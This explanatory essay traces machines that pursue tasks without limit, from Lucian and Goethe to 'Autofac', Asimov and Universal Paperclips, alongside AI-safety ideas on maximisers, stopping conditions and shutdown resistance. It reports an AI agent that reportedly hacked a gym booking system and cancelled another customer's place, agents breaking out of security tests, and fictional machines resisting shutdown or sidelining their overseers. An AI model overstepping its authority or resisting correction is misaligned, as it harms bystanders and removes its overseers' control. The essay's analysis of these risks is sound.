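# Machines that pursue a task without limit, in science fiction and AI safety

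## What it means for a task to have no limit

Science fiction often features a machine that does an ordinary job and doesn't stop when its owner would have wanted it to. Research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, uses the same figure as a worked example. In the simplest case, somebody orders a machine to fill a vessel, and it keeps pouring after the vessel is full until the room floods. Goethe told a version of this story in his 1797 poem *Der Zauberlehrling*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom fetches it without limit, and his commands to stop have no effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) retells the poem in a commentary on AI. Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice, and several writers on AI safety have used the film's broom as their example.

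At least three different faults could cause the flood in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The order may have no endpoint, as if the apprentice had asked for as much water as possible. It may have an endpoint that the broom never detects. Or the job may be finished or no longer wanted, but nobody can stop the broom. Stories and papers often fail to distinguish these faults, although the first requires a different order, the second a different way of deciding when there is enough water, and the third a working way to stop the broom.

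### A goal with no end

The broom is an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A kettle is not an agent. A household robot would be one if, on an order to make supper, it looked in the refrigerator, found no eggs and went out to buy some. No definition has won general agreement, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concedes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The boundary blurs in practice. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, treat OpenAI's Codex as an agent and its ChatGPT as a conversational tool, yet in the week they examined ChatGPT used an external tool in 21.9% of its turns and Codex in only 60.3%. (A turn is one stretch of work in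 response to a user's message.)

A *bounded task* is a goal that an agent can fully meet with limited space, time and effort, such as washing the plates now in the sink. An *open-ended goal* is one that an agent can always meet better by doing more, such as a factory's order to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip example appears in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The order covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, so the factory never finishes, and more effort always produces a better result, up to the most the factory can exert.

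Such a factory doesn't have to malfunction to keep running. Managers give people orders like "sell as many as you can" every day, usually without harm, because the salesperson gets tired, goes home and cares about other things. The order depends on these unstated limits, and a machine may not have them.

A system with a bounded goal can also contain a part with an open-ended one. Arbital and Nate Soares's *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017) both describe a system with a modest overall job and one component that tries to improve the use of computer memory as far as possible. Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, warned that a safe top-level goal may not matter if nobody has checked the parts.

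### An end that never registers

Most jobs people assign have an end, and a machine needs some way to detect it. A *stopping condition* is the test a system uses to determine whether its work is finished. In a toilet cistern, for example, the rising water lifts a float, which shuts the valve at a certain height. This crude design is useful because the cistern does nothing further to check that it is really full.

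Safety researchers study how a machine can cause harm even when every part works, and they describe the problem with terms from decision theory. A plan's *expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If a baker values a good cake at 10 and a burnt one at 0, a recipe with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 9. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the gain. A householder acting this way would go back to a locked front door to try the handle an eleventh time, because another check makes an open door very slightly less likely. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, so a satisficing householder tries the handle once and leaves for work.

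Both householders have the same goal, a locked door, but they choose their actions differently, and that difference can remove a limit that the goal seemed to contain. Arbital describes a broom whose job covers one cauldron, expires at one o'clock, and earns full marks once the cauldron is 90% full. A maximiser with that job still floods the workshop, because it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, and another bucket always makes that slightly more likely. Soares compares this with a broom that earns a point for every bucket it pours. The incentive to overfill is plain in that broom's order, whereas the cauldron order looks harmless and becomes open-ended because the broom maximises.

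A satisficing broom that needs only a 95% chance of a full cauldron can carry out an adequate plan and then stop. Arbital says, with some hedging, that this finally counts as a bounded task. But the threshold only allows the broom to stop and doesn't require it to, since a plan that floods the whole workshop also meets the 95% threshold. Open-ended goals can also be either maximised or satisficed. The goal of making more paperclips has no end point, but a factory that accepts any plan expected to yield a thousand clips has a point at which it may stop.

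### A machine that nobody can halt

If the cauldron is full, or the apprentice changes his mind, he needs a way to stop the work from outside, like the cancel button on a washing machine. Goethe's apprentice knows the spell that starts the broom but has forgotten the one that ends it, so a stop exists but he cannot use it. The film's broom is worse, because when Mickey tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and, in Arbital's description, builds further agents that go on pouring. A machine without a usable stop control is a familiar industrial hazard, but one that acts to keep the control from working is stranger, and its behavior needs an explanation that does not assume a will to live.

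The usual explanation relies on *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they help with another goal. A shopper hunts for the car keys without valuing keys for their own sake. Soares argues that a system that picks actions by their expected score, and models its surroundings well enough, will predict a lower score if somebody switches it off. Staying on then helps it fill the cauldron, just as extra buckets do. In his account, everything the broom does follows from the program Mickey wrote, so it never rebels. He claims only that designers must do extra work to build a system that does not look for ways around the switch, not that people could never shut one down. The argument applies to agents that search for high expected scores, and how well any existing AI system fits that description has to be established separately.

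These faults are dangerous in combination. A cistern with a working float valve doesn't need a cancel button, and a factory with an endless order does little damage if the foreman can shut it down at five o'clock. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" causes a flood only if it keeps fetching water, for whatever reason, and nobody present can stop it in time.

### Words taken for purpose

In all of these cases, the machine also follows the wording of an order rather than its purpose. "As many as possible" meant as many as the firm could sell, and "full" meant full enough to wash with. "Fill the cauldron" meant fill it unless I tell you to leave it, but no one thinks to state that exception.

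In Soares's version of the story, Mickey writes down a score for a full cauldron and leaves out everything else he cares about, including a dry floor. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system optimising a function of many variables will often push the ones its objective leaves out to extreme values. For example, a removal firm paid only for speed may break the crockery to finish sooner.

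A machine can also follow an instruction literally without working past the end of the task. In August 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu described an Australian man whose AI agent reportedly got him into a full Pilates class by hacking the gym's booking system and cancelling another customer's reservation. Booking a class is a bounded task, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent continued after completing it. The harm came from how the agent got the booking, so a limit on how long it worked would not have helped the other customer. In the same article, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, compared such agents to the genie of folklore, which grants exactly what someone asks for.

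### Why the question is practical in 2026

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the defining feature of AI agents is that they keep working after the user steps away, for example to shower or sleep. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee's Codex agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, though OpenAI's staff are far heavier users than its customers. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports a run in which the model GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption, but this was one demonstration that OpenAI chose to publish.

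Ordinary runs are much shorter. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. Among the longest one in a thousand runs, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives time horizons of many hours for recent systems. These horizons measure the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. METR says they are not the time an agent can act alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

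The stopping condition matters more when an agent runs for a long time. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* advertises "goals and loops" that keep agents working until a task is finished, so when they stop depends on what counts as finished. Supervision also changes. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, while the share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to around 9%. People stop checking each step and rely more on being able to interrupt, which Goethe's apprentice could not do. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for interruptions, 17% fell under the heading that Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. The figure is rough, because Claude was sorting interruptions of its own work and the heading combines doing too much with doing too little, but it suggests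 that some users already routinely stop agents that have gone on too long.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Soares calls the flooding scene in *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The film is not evidence for that judgement, because its makers chose to have the broom flood the room and could as easily have chosen otherwise. A story shows that a failure is conceivable by letting an audience follow how each step leads to the next. It may also give people a name for the failure before they meet it. It does not show how likely the failure is or whether any machine could be built that would fail that way.

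Soares relies on an argument by thought experiment, and Arbital's broom with its one-o'clock deadline is another. Thought experiments of this sort are stories with their assumptions written out, so that a reader can check what follows from them. A mathematical proof makes that check rigorous. If an agent maximises expected utility, can never be certain of success, can always take some further action that raises the probability of success a little, and loses no utility through effort, then it never has a reason to stop. The conclusion no longer follows if any one of those conditions fails. The proof applies to every agent that fits the assumptions, including agents nobody has built, but it doesn't show whether a given product fits them.

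Researchers address that gap with experiments. They put particular systems in a particular set-up, count how often each one stops or keeps going, and can change one condition to see whether the count changes. The results describe those systems in that set-up, but developers replace their models within months, and a model may behave differently in a test than at work. Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting but give researchers less information about what happened. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible, but it could not tell whether some of the actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

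An incident shows that something can happen with a real system and real consequences. It doesn't show how often, since nobody counts the bookings that went smoothly, and the first account often comes from a company with an interest in how it sounds. Thickstun, discussing the summer's cases in which agents broke out of security tests, called the companies' reports a "sales pitch" that exaggerates what their systems can do. Schneier replied that similar behaviour had since turned up in other evaluations, including those of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Schneier's argument is stronger on this point, because a publicity stunt by one firm would not explain what a government body found in its own tests. But Thickstun's other warning still holds, that a series of such cases is a long way from the uncontrollable machine of science fiction.

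## Stories of machines whose work does not end

The uncontrollable machine is much older than science fiction. In Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a Greek satire of the second century AD that A. M. Harmon translated in 1921, Eucrates tells his guests about Pancrates, a magician he once travelled with in Egypt. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates dressed a broom, a door bar or a pestle in clothes and said a spell over it. The object then drew water, bought provisions and cooked until a second spell turned it back into wood. Pancrates wouldn't teach the trick, but Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the three-syllable starting spell.

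The next day, while Pancrates was out, Eucrates dressed the pestle and told it to carry water. It filled a jar and brought it in. He told it to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept carrying water until it had flooded the house. He cut it in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar. Pancrates came home, turned both halves back into wood, and left Eucrates for good.

Eucrates didn't say how much water the pestle should carry, but that omission caused little of the damage. He told the pestle to stop after a single jar, before it had brought too much, and his words had no effect. Years later, he admits that he still knows the magic only "half way". Lucian doesn't expect anyone to believe Eucrates. The tale follows others about a snake-footed giantess and a dead wife who comes back to complain about a missing sandal, and the sceptical narrator dismisses them all as "buncombe".

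### What the apprentice ordered

The open-access edition of Lucian's dialogue names it as the inspiration for Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling*. Goethe drops the dinner party and has the apprentice tell the story as it happens, knowing no more than the reader does. Carl Loewe later set the poem to music, and the text of his setting appears beside an English version by Richard Stokes.

The apprentice's order differs slightly between the two languages. In Stokes's English, the water is to "fill the bath", a task that ends when the bath is full. In the German, the water is to flow *zum Zwecke*, "for the purpose", and pour out for the bath in a rich, full gush, but the apprentice doesn't say how much is enough.

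At first this hardly matters, because the apprentice is standing there watching. By the broom's second trip, the tub and every basin in the house are filling. He tells the broom to stop because it has brought enough water, and only then realizes he has forgotten the word that stops it. He tries to grab it, threatens it and finally splits it with a hatchet, but both halves get up and run for water. With the hall and stairs flooded, he shouts for his master, who sends the brooms into the corner with a few short lines.

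As the water rises, the apprentice starts to blame the broom's character. He accuses it of spite, calls it a creature from hell and is frightened by the look on its face. Readers have only his word that the broom is malicious. It is still doing what it did on its first trip, and it has a face only because he ordered it to have a head.

In the poem, the fault lies with the apprentice rather than the magic. The master's closing speech in German repeats the word for "purpose" from the apprentice's order, saying that only the old master calls up spirits *zu seinem Zwecke*, "for his purpose". (Stokes leaves out the phrase both times.) The spell is safe with someone who knows all of it, so the remedy is to leave magic to the qualified. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, later used the poem to warn about automatic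 machines. These pose a harder problem than Goethe's if nobody yet knows how to stop them.

Disney's version in *Fantasia* has music instead of words, so Mickey shows the broom what to do by leading it to the fountain and back to the vat, then has it repeat the trip. His demonstration doesn't show the broom when to stop. Mickey then falls asleep in the sorcerer's chair and dreams of commanding the stars and the sea. Goethe's apprentice notices the trouble as it begins, but Mickey wakes up after the room has flooded. When he chops up the broom, every splinter grows into a new one with its own pair of buckets. He searches the sorcerer's book for a counterspell until his master returns and parts the water.

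### "Autofac": a shutdown rule that nobody can satisfy

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955, and Fandom's *Autofac* reproduces the text. In the story, a planet-wide network of automatic factories began supplying the population early in a world war. The Institute of Applied Cybernetics controlled the network, but the war cut communications before the Institute could pass on the means of controlling it. The war is now over, and driverless trucks still bring the survivors food, clothing, razor blades and radios. Each factory keeps to its own district, but nothing limits the network as a whole. It has used up half a dozen basic minerals and has sent out teams to find more.

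A man named O'Neill wants to shut the network down while there is still something left to rebuild with. He writes down each thing his group tries so that they don't repeat themselves, and the plot follows his list.

They start by smashing a delivery on the road. The truck stops, radios its factory and drops an identical load. Each time they put the second load back on the truck, it tips the load off again. Neither act registers as a refusal, because the truck replaces a broken delivery and treats a returned one as not yet made.

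Next they drink some of the milk and spit it out in front of the truck's sensors, shouting. The truck ejects a complaint form with a list of possible defects. O'Neill tells the others to leave the boxes blank, because the factory would test the milk for any defect they ticked, find nothing and ignore the complaint. In the space for further remarks they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word means nothing, so the factory can't test for it and has to send a representative to ask about it.

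The representative, a machine on legs, says it can't think in concepts. It reports that the milk meets every standard and asks what "pizzled" means. O'Neill sees his chance and defines it as the condition of a product made when no need for it exists. The machine answers that its analysis shows a need for milk in the area, that milk is essential to the human diet under its original instructions, and that nobody else makes any. O'Neill says they would rather go without, but the machine objects that this is contrary to its instructions. He finally tells it that the war is over and it should shut down. The machine replies that its shutdown cycle is "not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling finds no outside production, so it will keep producing.

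The network therefore has a stopping condition, which is sensible in principle because an emergency supplier should close once ordinary suppliers have taken over. But the factories hold all the equipment and take the raw materials, so no ordinary supplier can start up. One of O'Neill's companions, Perine, sees this at once and shouts it at the departing machine. Another, Morrison, decides that the designers rigged the rule on purpose, but nothing in the story supports him. The Institute may have assumed that its own people would still be there to hand over control.

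Morrison attacks the representative with a steel pipe. A repair team collects the pieces, and an exact duplicate walks through the door. It complains that the network is dangerously short of raw materials, which gives O'Neill his next idea. His group studies back orders and learns that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories both lack tungsten. They strip the settlements of cutting tools, magnets and surgical instruments and pile the metal at a spot equally far from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines arrive first and begin carting it off, and then Detroit's ram the carts. Within hours both sides are bringing up guns, and soon they are recruiting allies among the other factories. The settlements receive notice that all shipments are suspended.

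The plan works. Thirteen months later the factories have bombed one another to pieces, but the settlers live miserably, with ragged crops and hand-made tools. Looking at what is left of the settlement, O'Neill wonders aloud whether this was what they were after. The network had been right that people needed its supplies. Earlier in the story, O'Neill flies over survivors beyond the factories' reach who are starving as they try to rebuild with their bare hands. But he disputed who should run production and how much of the planet it would consume, and a test of whether people need milk could not settle those questions.

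O'Neill and Morrison climb down into the wrecked Kansas City factory to look for machinery they can use. They feel a vibration under the lowest level, cut through the floor with a blowtorch, and glimpse a working assembly line before a machine seals the hole. The line is making small pellets, which a nozzle hidden among the vines shoots into the sky in random directions. O'Neill finds one that has split open. Machines smaller than ants are crawling out of it and building a miniature copy of the factory. He guesses that some pellets may be leaving the Earth, and can't decide whether it is better or worse to be back at the start.

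### Goods that nobody can refuse

*Galaxy* printed a comic story about much the same problem four years later. Frederik Pohl's "The Waging of the Peace" appeared in the August 1959 issue, according to Author Wars' *The Waging of the Peace*, and then in his collection *The Man Who Ate the World*, which SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik* dates to 1960. In an earlier story, a small-town mayor named Jack Tighe becomes president after a nuclear war, in a country that advertising has overrun. In this sequel, he has banned advertising and every other sales technique. Bill Cossett, a car dealer, goes to ask Tighe to relax the ban, but the government conscripts Cossett and sends him to help besiege a factory.

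The factory lies underground, almost invulnerable, and makes consumer products without pause. Its instructions cover making and shipping the goods, but don't allow for the fact that the public has stopped buying them. In an ordinary business, unsold stock piles up, the owner loses money and production falls. Here automated trucks carry the goods out under heavy guard, and the army has to destroy each truck with ammunition it can barely spare. The factory also adapts to every attack, so it becomes harder to defeat each time.

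Tighe's secretary suggests sending people inside disguised as raw materials. Cossett and his colleagues get in this way and cut off the factory's supplies. While the besiegers celebrate with a picnic near the exit, another truck comes out. They destroy it, and shiny objects float up from the broken crates. The factory has learned to make its products out of force fields, so it no longer needs any materials, and nobody will ever be able to get rid of the old models.

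Dick's characters had one advantage over the factories, which was that the factories needed raw materials. O'Neill could set them against each other because they were running short of tungsten. Pohl's ending removes that advantage, because his factory makes goods from nothing. The harm to people also differs. Dick's network supplies the present by using up what people will need in the future, while Pohl's public is healthy enough but has far too many appliances. "Supply without demand" fits Pohl much better than Dick, whose survivors want the food but object to the supplier.

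In Pohl's "The Midas Plague", as Kirkus Reviews summarised it in 1983, a man hits on the idea of using robots to consume what robots make. This uses up the surplus without stopping the factories. The reviewer found the stories in that collection implausible at times and felt that Pohl's satire often went astray. The crates of floating force fields are also implausible. But Pohl was mocking an economy that treats buying as a duty, and a factory whose goods people cannot refuse serves that satire even if the physics doesn't work.

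### Playing the optimiser

In the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, the player is an AI with the open-ended goal of making paperclips, whereas the stories above all put the audience on the side of the people trying to stop the machine. Frank Lantz of New York University released the game on 9 October 2017 and took its premise from a well-known thought experiment in philosophy.

The game opens with a nearly blank page and a button that makes one clip per click. The player sells the clips, sets the price, watches a figure for public demand, and spends the income on wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically. As production passes certain milestones, the AI's human owners grant it more "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory. These make research projects possible. Some projects improve the machines, and others, such as a cure for cancer, earn more trust.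 The first stage ends when the player releases a fleet of "HypnoDrones" on the population. The price, the demand figure and the money then disappear from the screen.

In the next stage, the player uses the Earth as raw material. Some drones gather matter, others turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. The player has to supply power for all of them. When the planet is used up, the player launches probes that travel through space and copy themselves. The player divides each probe's limited design points among qualities such as speed, copying and resistance to hazards. Some copies undergo "value drift", stop working for the player and become an enemy fleet, so the player also has to put points into combat.

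The game ends when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips. Shortly before that, the probes whose values have drifted offer the player a fresh start in another universe. If the player refuses, they dismantle the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own computers to make the last few clips. The AI's instructions set no limit, so it stops only when it has nothing left to use.

Each step in the game is a reasonable answer to the problem on the screen, even though a summary of the plot makes the AI sound monstrous. When growth stalls, the player looks for whatever will get it moving again. The HypnoDrones appear as one more project to save up for, like the better wire before them. Anyone who has spent an hour adjusting the price of paperclips to suit the public may well feel relieved when the public no longer affects the calculation. The player needn't dislike people to take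 these steps. The game shows a rising number and hardly mentions people, and the player becomes single-minded in a way that a reader might have expected only from a strange machine.

*Universal Paperclips* shows how people respond to a rising number. Lantz was working in an established genre, the incremental game, which already had ways to keep players clicking for no purpose. *Cookie Clicker* (2013), for example, has players accumulate cookies and has no conventional ending. The pull that players feel in *Universal Paperclips* therefore comes partly from the genre's techniques, and is poor evidence of how a real AI system would choose. Unlike Goethe's apprentice, players can stop at any time by closing the browser tab, though nothing in the game rewards them for doing so.

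### Why breaking the machine makes it worse

Since Lucian, authors have ruled out the first solution a reader would think of for a runaway broom, which is to break it. When the apprentice chops the water carrier with an axe, it becomes two. If each round of chopping split every broom in two, ten rounds would produce 1,024. In Disney's version, the splinters come to life, which creates an army faster.

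These machines do not need to copy themselves to keep running. In Lucian, Goethe and Loewe, a single water carrier is already flooding the house when the axe comes out, and Pohl's factory defeats an army by adapting, without founding a second factory. Copying removes the easy ending from a plot. It also makes the person in charge partly responsible for the disaster, since the brooms multiply only because he attacked them.

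Repair has the same effect on a smaller scale. Before "Autofac" begins, O'Neill shorts out the Chicago factory's fence and steals some of its data tapes, and the factory replaces the fence with a better one. When his friends beat the representative to pieces, he complains that they are only teaching the network to build more defences.

"Autofac" was one of the earliest stories about machines that reproduce, though Dick had already written about robots that design and build new robots in "Second Variety" (1953). Unlike in the broom tales, the machine makes the copies itself, on a line set to keep running after the rest of the factory has gone. The problem is also larger in scale, because the pellets land anywhere, while the flood was confined to one house and each factory to its own district.

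Dick doesn't explain how the new factories would get their raw materials. The old network was running out of tungsten and had already exhausted other minerals, and a seed that lands on slag will face the same shortage. The brooms needed no materials because they were magic, but a factory the size of a matchbox would have to find metal, and the story ends before showing whether it does.

The copies don't necessarily work together, either. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are equal in every respect and follow the same sort of instructions, which make them enemies once both need the same heap of metal. In Lantz's game the trouble comes from copies that no longer share the original goal, but Dick's factories fight while still following theirs. O'Neill's only workable plan relies on this conflict, though the fighting also ruins the settlements.

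### No box for "enough"

The people in these stories nearly always say that they have had enough, but they have no way of saying it that changes what the machine does. Some say it early, as Eucrates does after one jar.

The clearest case is the complaint form in "Autofac", which has no option for a customer who finds nothing wrong with the milk but wants no more of it. In Fandom's text, the choices Morrison reads out include contaminated, sour, rancid, crushed, bent, soiled and wrongly labelled. Every option he reads describes a defect in the product. The designers had thought about feedback with some care, down to the little stick for punching the boxes, but they planned only for feedback that would improve the milk.

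At the start of Lantz's game, the public can slow production by not buying. If the player makes more clips than people will buy, unsold stock builds up and income falls. The player gets past this stage by making the public's wishes irrelevant. In Pohl's story, the public's wishes are already irrelevant when the story begins, and people can refuse a delivery only by shooting at the truck.

An off switch alone would not have solved the problem for each machine. Dick's network was built for a war, and an enemy could easily have sabotaged a supply system that shut down whenever three men at a roadside asked it to. Some of the survivors might also have objected to a shutdown, given what happened to them when the trucks stopped coming. Somebody has to decide who may stop the machine on everyone's behalf, and the Institute seems to have reserved that authority for itself.

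Pancrates prudently kept his spells secret so that nobody else could use them. But he spoke the starting spell where Eucrates could overhear it, and Eucrates never learned the spell that would have let him stop the work.

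## Stories of machines that take an order too literally

The machines in those stories mostly do the job that people had in mind, and they cause damage by carrying on with it. In other works, a machine takes its order too literally and does something that fits the words but that nobody wanted. It may then stop at once. In some of these works, a person names a result but not how to reach it. In others, the machine also has standing rules, and the outcome depends on whether the rules or the order is stronger.

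### A result with no method

The usual model for a wish granted to the letter is W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a magic charm, rather than a machine, grants the wish. A sergeant-major back from India shows the White family a dried paw that a fakir, or holy man, has enchanted to grant three men three wishes each. Mr White can't think of anything he needs, so at his son Herbert's suggestion he wishes for two hundred pounds to pay off the house. The next day, machinery at Herbert's workplace catches and kills him. The firm accepts no liability but offers his parents two hundred pounds in compensation.

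Mr White's wish specifies only an amount. He doesn't say where the money may come from or what harm may be done to get it, because hardly anyone who wanted £200 would think to. The paw delivers only what he asked for, and only once, so a limit on how much it delivered, or for how long, would not have saved Herbert. The Australian whose AI agent reportedly cancelled a stranger's gym booking had the same kind of trouble on a much smaller scale. When a real system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose, researchers call it *specification gaming*.

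About a week after the funeral, Mrs White makes her husband use the second wish to bring their son Herbert back to life, and again he names a result without setting any conditions. That night somebody knocks at the door. While his wife struggles with the bolt, Mr White, who has seen what the machinery did to the body, finds the paw and makes his last wish, which Jacobs doesn't put into words. The knocking stops and the road outside is empty. In some folk tales about three wishes, the last one puts everything back as it was at the start, but this one seems to cancel only the second, leaving Herbert dead.

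The paw is an imperfect model for a machine because its spell is meant to cause harm. The fakir wanted to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it will be sorry. If Mr White had wished for £200 without harm to his family, the spell might well have made him regret it in some other way. A machine that follows wording needn't have that purpose. It takes whatever route scores best on what the order mentions, and that route may be harmless.

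In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Hogan (1979) describes a computer network that endangers people without malice. The network manages a civilisation that has become too complicated for people to run, including construction on the Moon. Engineers there ask it to clear a ridge. Because it would be quicker than digging machinery, the network uses a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult for throwing lunar rock into space. It bombards the ridge with rock, and people working nearby barely survive.

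A human foreman would get the workers out first without being told, and would probably call to check that a bombardment was really wanted. The jacket text of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, as given on Goodreads, attributes a series of near-fatal accidents to a computer that was "only logical" and lacked common sense. The request gave the network no reason to prefer a slower method that was safe for the workers, so better logic would not have protected them.

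The repair droids in "The Girl in the Fireplace", a 2006 episode of the British television series *Doctor Who* written by Steven Moffat, also act without malice. Their job is to mend a damaged spaceship in the 51st century, and when they run out of parts, they kill the crew and use the crew's organs. The Doctor, the series' time-travelling protagonist, concludes that nobody had told the droids the crew didn't count as supplies. The crew presumably wanted the ship repaired so they could go on living in it, but the droids' instructions covered only the ship.

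The last part the droids need is a replacement for the ship's computer, and they choose the brain of Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV. They believe it will fit only if she and the ship are the same age, so they open windows into eighteenth-century France until they find her at 37. When the Doctor's companion Rose asks why they want her in particular, a droid answers only, "We are the same." The Doctor never finds out what this means, but the final shot shows the audience that the ship is called the *SS Madame de Pompadour*, so the droids had matched her to it by name and age.

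A mechanic who orders a part by its label also assumes that whatever carries the label is a part, and this is usually true. A rule against using the crew for parts would have saved them but not Madame de Pompadour, who wasn't a crew member. Whoever wrote the droids' instructions would also have had to foresee the danger to her.

### A weak order and a strong rule

A machine can also fail by neither finishing a job nor giving it up. In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, arrive at an abandoned mining station on Mercury and find that the photocell banks protecting it from the Sun are failing. They need a kilogram of selenium for repairs, so Donovan sends Speedy, an advanced robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy hasn't come back. Donovan has tracked the robot by radio for two of those hours, and in that time it has circled the pool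 four times.

Asimov's robots follow three rules, which Powell recites:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first rule.
3. It must protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't conflict with the first two.

The second rule outranks the third, so Speedy should accept the danger and fetch the selenium. But the ranking works through what Powell calls potentials, which are drives in the robot's brain whose strength varies with the situation. An order normally produces a stronger drive than self-protection does. Speedy's manufacturer, however, had strengthened the third rule because the robot cost as much as a battleship. Donovan, who thought the errand was routine, had told Speedy only that they needed some selenium and where to find it, then said, "Go get it." The casual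 wording produced a weak drive to obey.

Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks the iron in the robot's body. The danger rises as Speedy gets closer, while the pull of the order is the same everywhere. Far from the pool, the pull of the order is stronger than the push of the danger, so the robot advances. Close in, the push is stronger, so it retreats. At one distance the two are equal, and the robot returns to that distance if it steps inward or outward. The points at that distance form a circle around the pool.

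The balance explains why Speedy stays on the circle, but not why it keeps running instead of standing still. Powell, who admits he isn't a robot specialist, suggests that the conflict has disturbed about half of the robot's brain, which would also account for its staggering and its snatches of Gilbert and Sullivan. Donovan's order has an endpoint, a kilogram of selenium, but no time limit. An instruction to come back after an hour without progress might have helped, if the robot could still have acted on it.

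The engineers first try to call Speedy back. Radio barely works beyond two miles on that side of Mercury, so they ride out on two old robots until they are close enough to shout. Speedy treats this as a game and runs off. Since they can't strengthen the order, Donovan proposes increasing the danger. They have the old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, where the heat breaks the acid down and releases carbon monoxide. Speedy retreats towards them, but raising *D(r)* has only moved the point of balance further out, and the robot drifts back to its circle as the gas disperses.

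Powell then turns to the first rule, which doesn't depend on the distance to the pool. He walks into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for about twenty minutes, and goes too far to get back on his own. His first plea brings Speedy one step forward. When he shouts that he is dying, the drive to protect him outweighs the other two, and the robot recovers and carries him into the shade.

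Donovan afterwards sends Speedy to a different pool for selenium, with orders to get it "at all cost", and it returns in just over 42 minutes. Either the firmer order or the change of pool could explain the success, since the second pool may have had no gas. By Powell's theory, a strong enough order would have taken Speedy to the first pool as well, though it might have destroyed the robot. Wording like "at all cost" would have been disastrous with the *Doctor Who* droids. It is safer with Speedy only because the first rule still ranks above any order.

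That rule also has a drawback, because a machine that puts a person's safety above that person's orders can't be told to stop protecting him. While Powell stands in the sun, the old robot he rode comes to rescue him, although its makers built it not to move without a rider. He orders it to stay away because he wants the faster robot, but it ignores him.

### Protection without a limit

Jack Williamson built the plot of "With Folded Hands ..." around that problem. The story was published in 1947 in *Astounding Science Fiction*, the magazine that had printed "Runaround". He wrote it after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, worried that people might create disasters with the best intentions. Underhill, who sells simple household robots in a small town, faces new competition from sleek black machines called humanoids. They follow a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men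 from harm". They work for free, and soon they replace the police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business.

Obedience comes before protection in the directive, but the humanoids obey only as far as they consider it safe. Almost everything people do carries some risk, and the directive sets no acceptable level, so the humanoids watch everyone closely and forbid whatever might hurt them. They are like someone who keeps checking a locked door, except that they restrict other people's lives to become more certain.

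The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm. Unlike the factory in "Autofac", whose complaint form allows for a fault in the milk, they treat a man's objection to their care as a symptom and operate on his brain until he is content.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He had discovered a new physical force on the distant planet Wing IV, and other people used it in a war that destroyed his world. He designed the humanoids to prevent another such war, and he made them proof against human interference so that nobody could turn them into weapons. The precaution was reasonable, since anyone able to override the machines could also misuse them. But Sledge made no exception for himself, so he couldn't correct them when he saw what they were doing.

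Sledge and Underhill build a device to destroy the humanoids' centre on Wing IV from a distance, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery, and he comes back cheerful, with no memory of having invented them. A humanoid drives Underhill home. Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

Asimov later treated a similar development more favourably. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called Machines manage the world's economy, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that their small mistakes are deliberate. The Machines are reducing the influence of people who oppose them, because humanity would suffer without their management. Calvin accepts that people have lost control of their future and thinks they may be better off. Her view is easier to share than it would be in Underhill's town, because the Machines leave most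 people free to live as they like. But in both stories, a rule against harm leads the machines to protect their own position from the people they serve.

### A machine with better judgement

After the accident on the Moon, Hogan's characters, led by the scientist Raymond Dyer, try to build a computer that takes orders less literally. A computer with judgement would presumably recognise that nobody wants a ridge cleared if that would harm the workers beside it. However, it would also make more decisions of its own, and the jacket text raises a new problem, which is whether people could turn it off.

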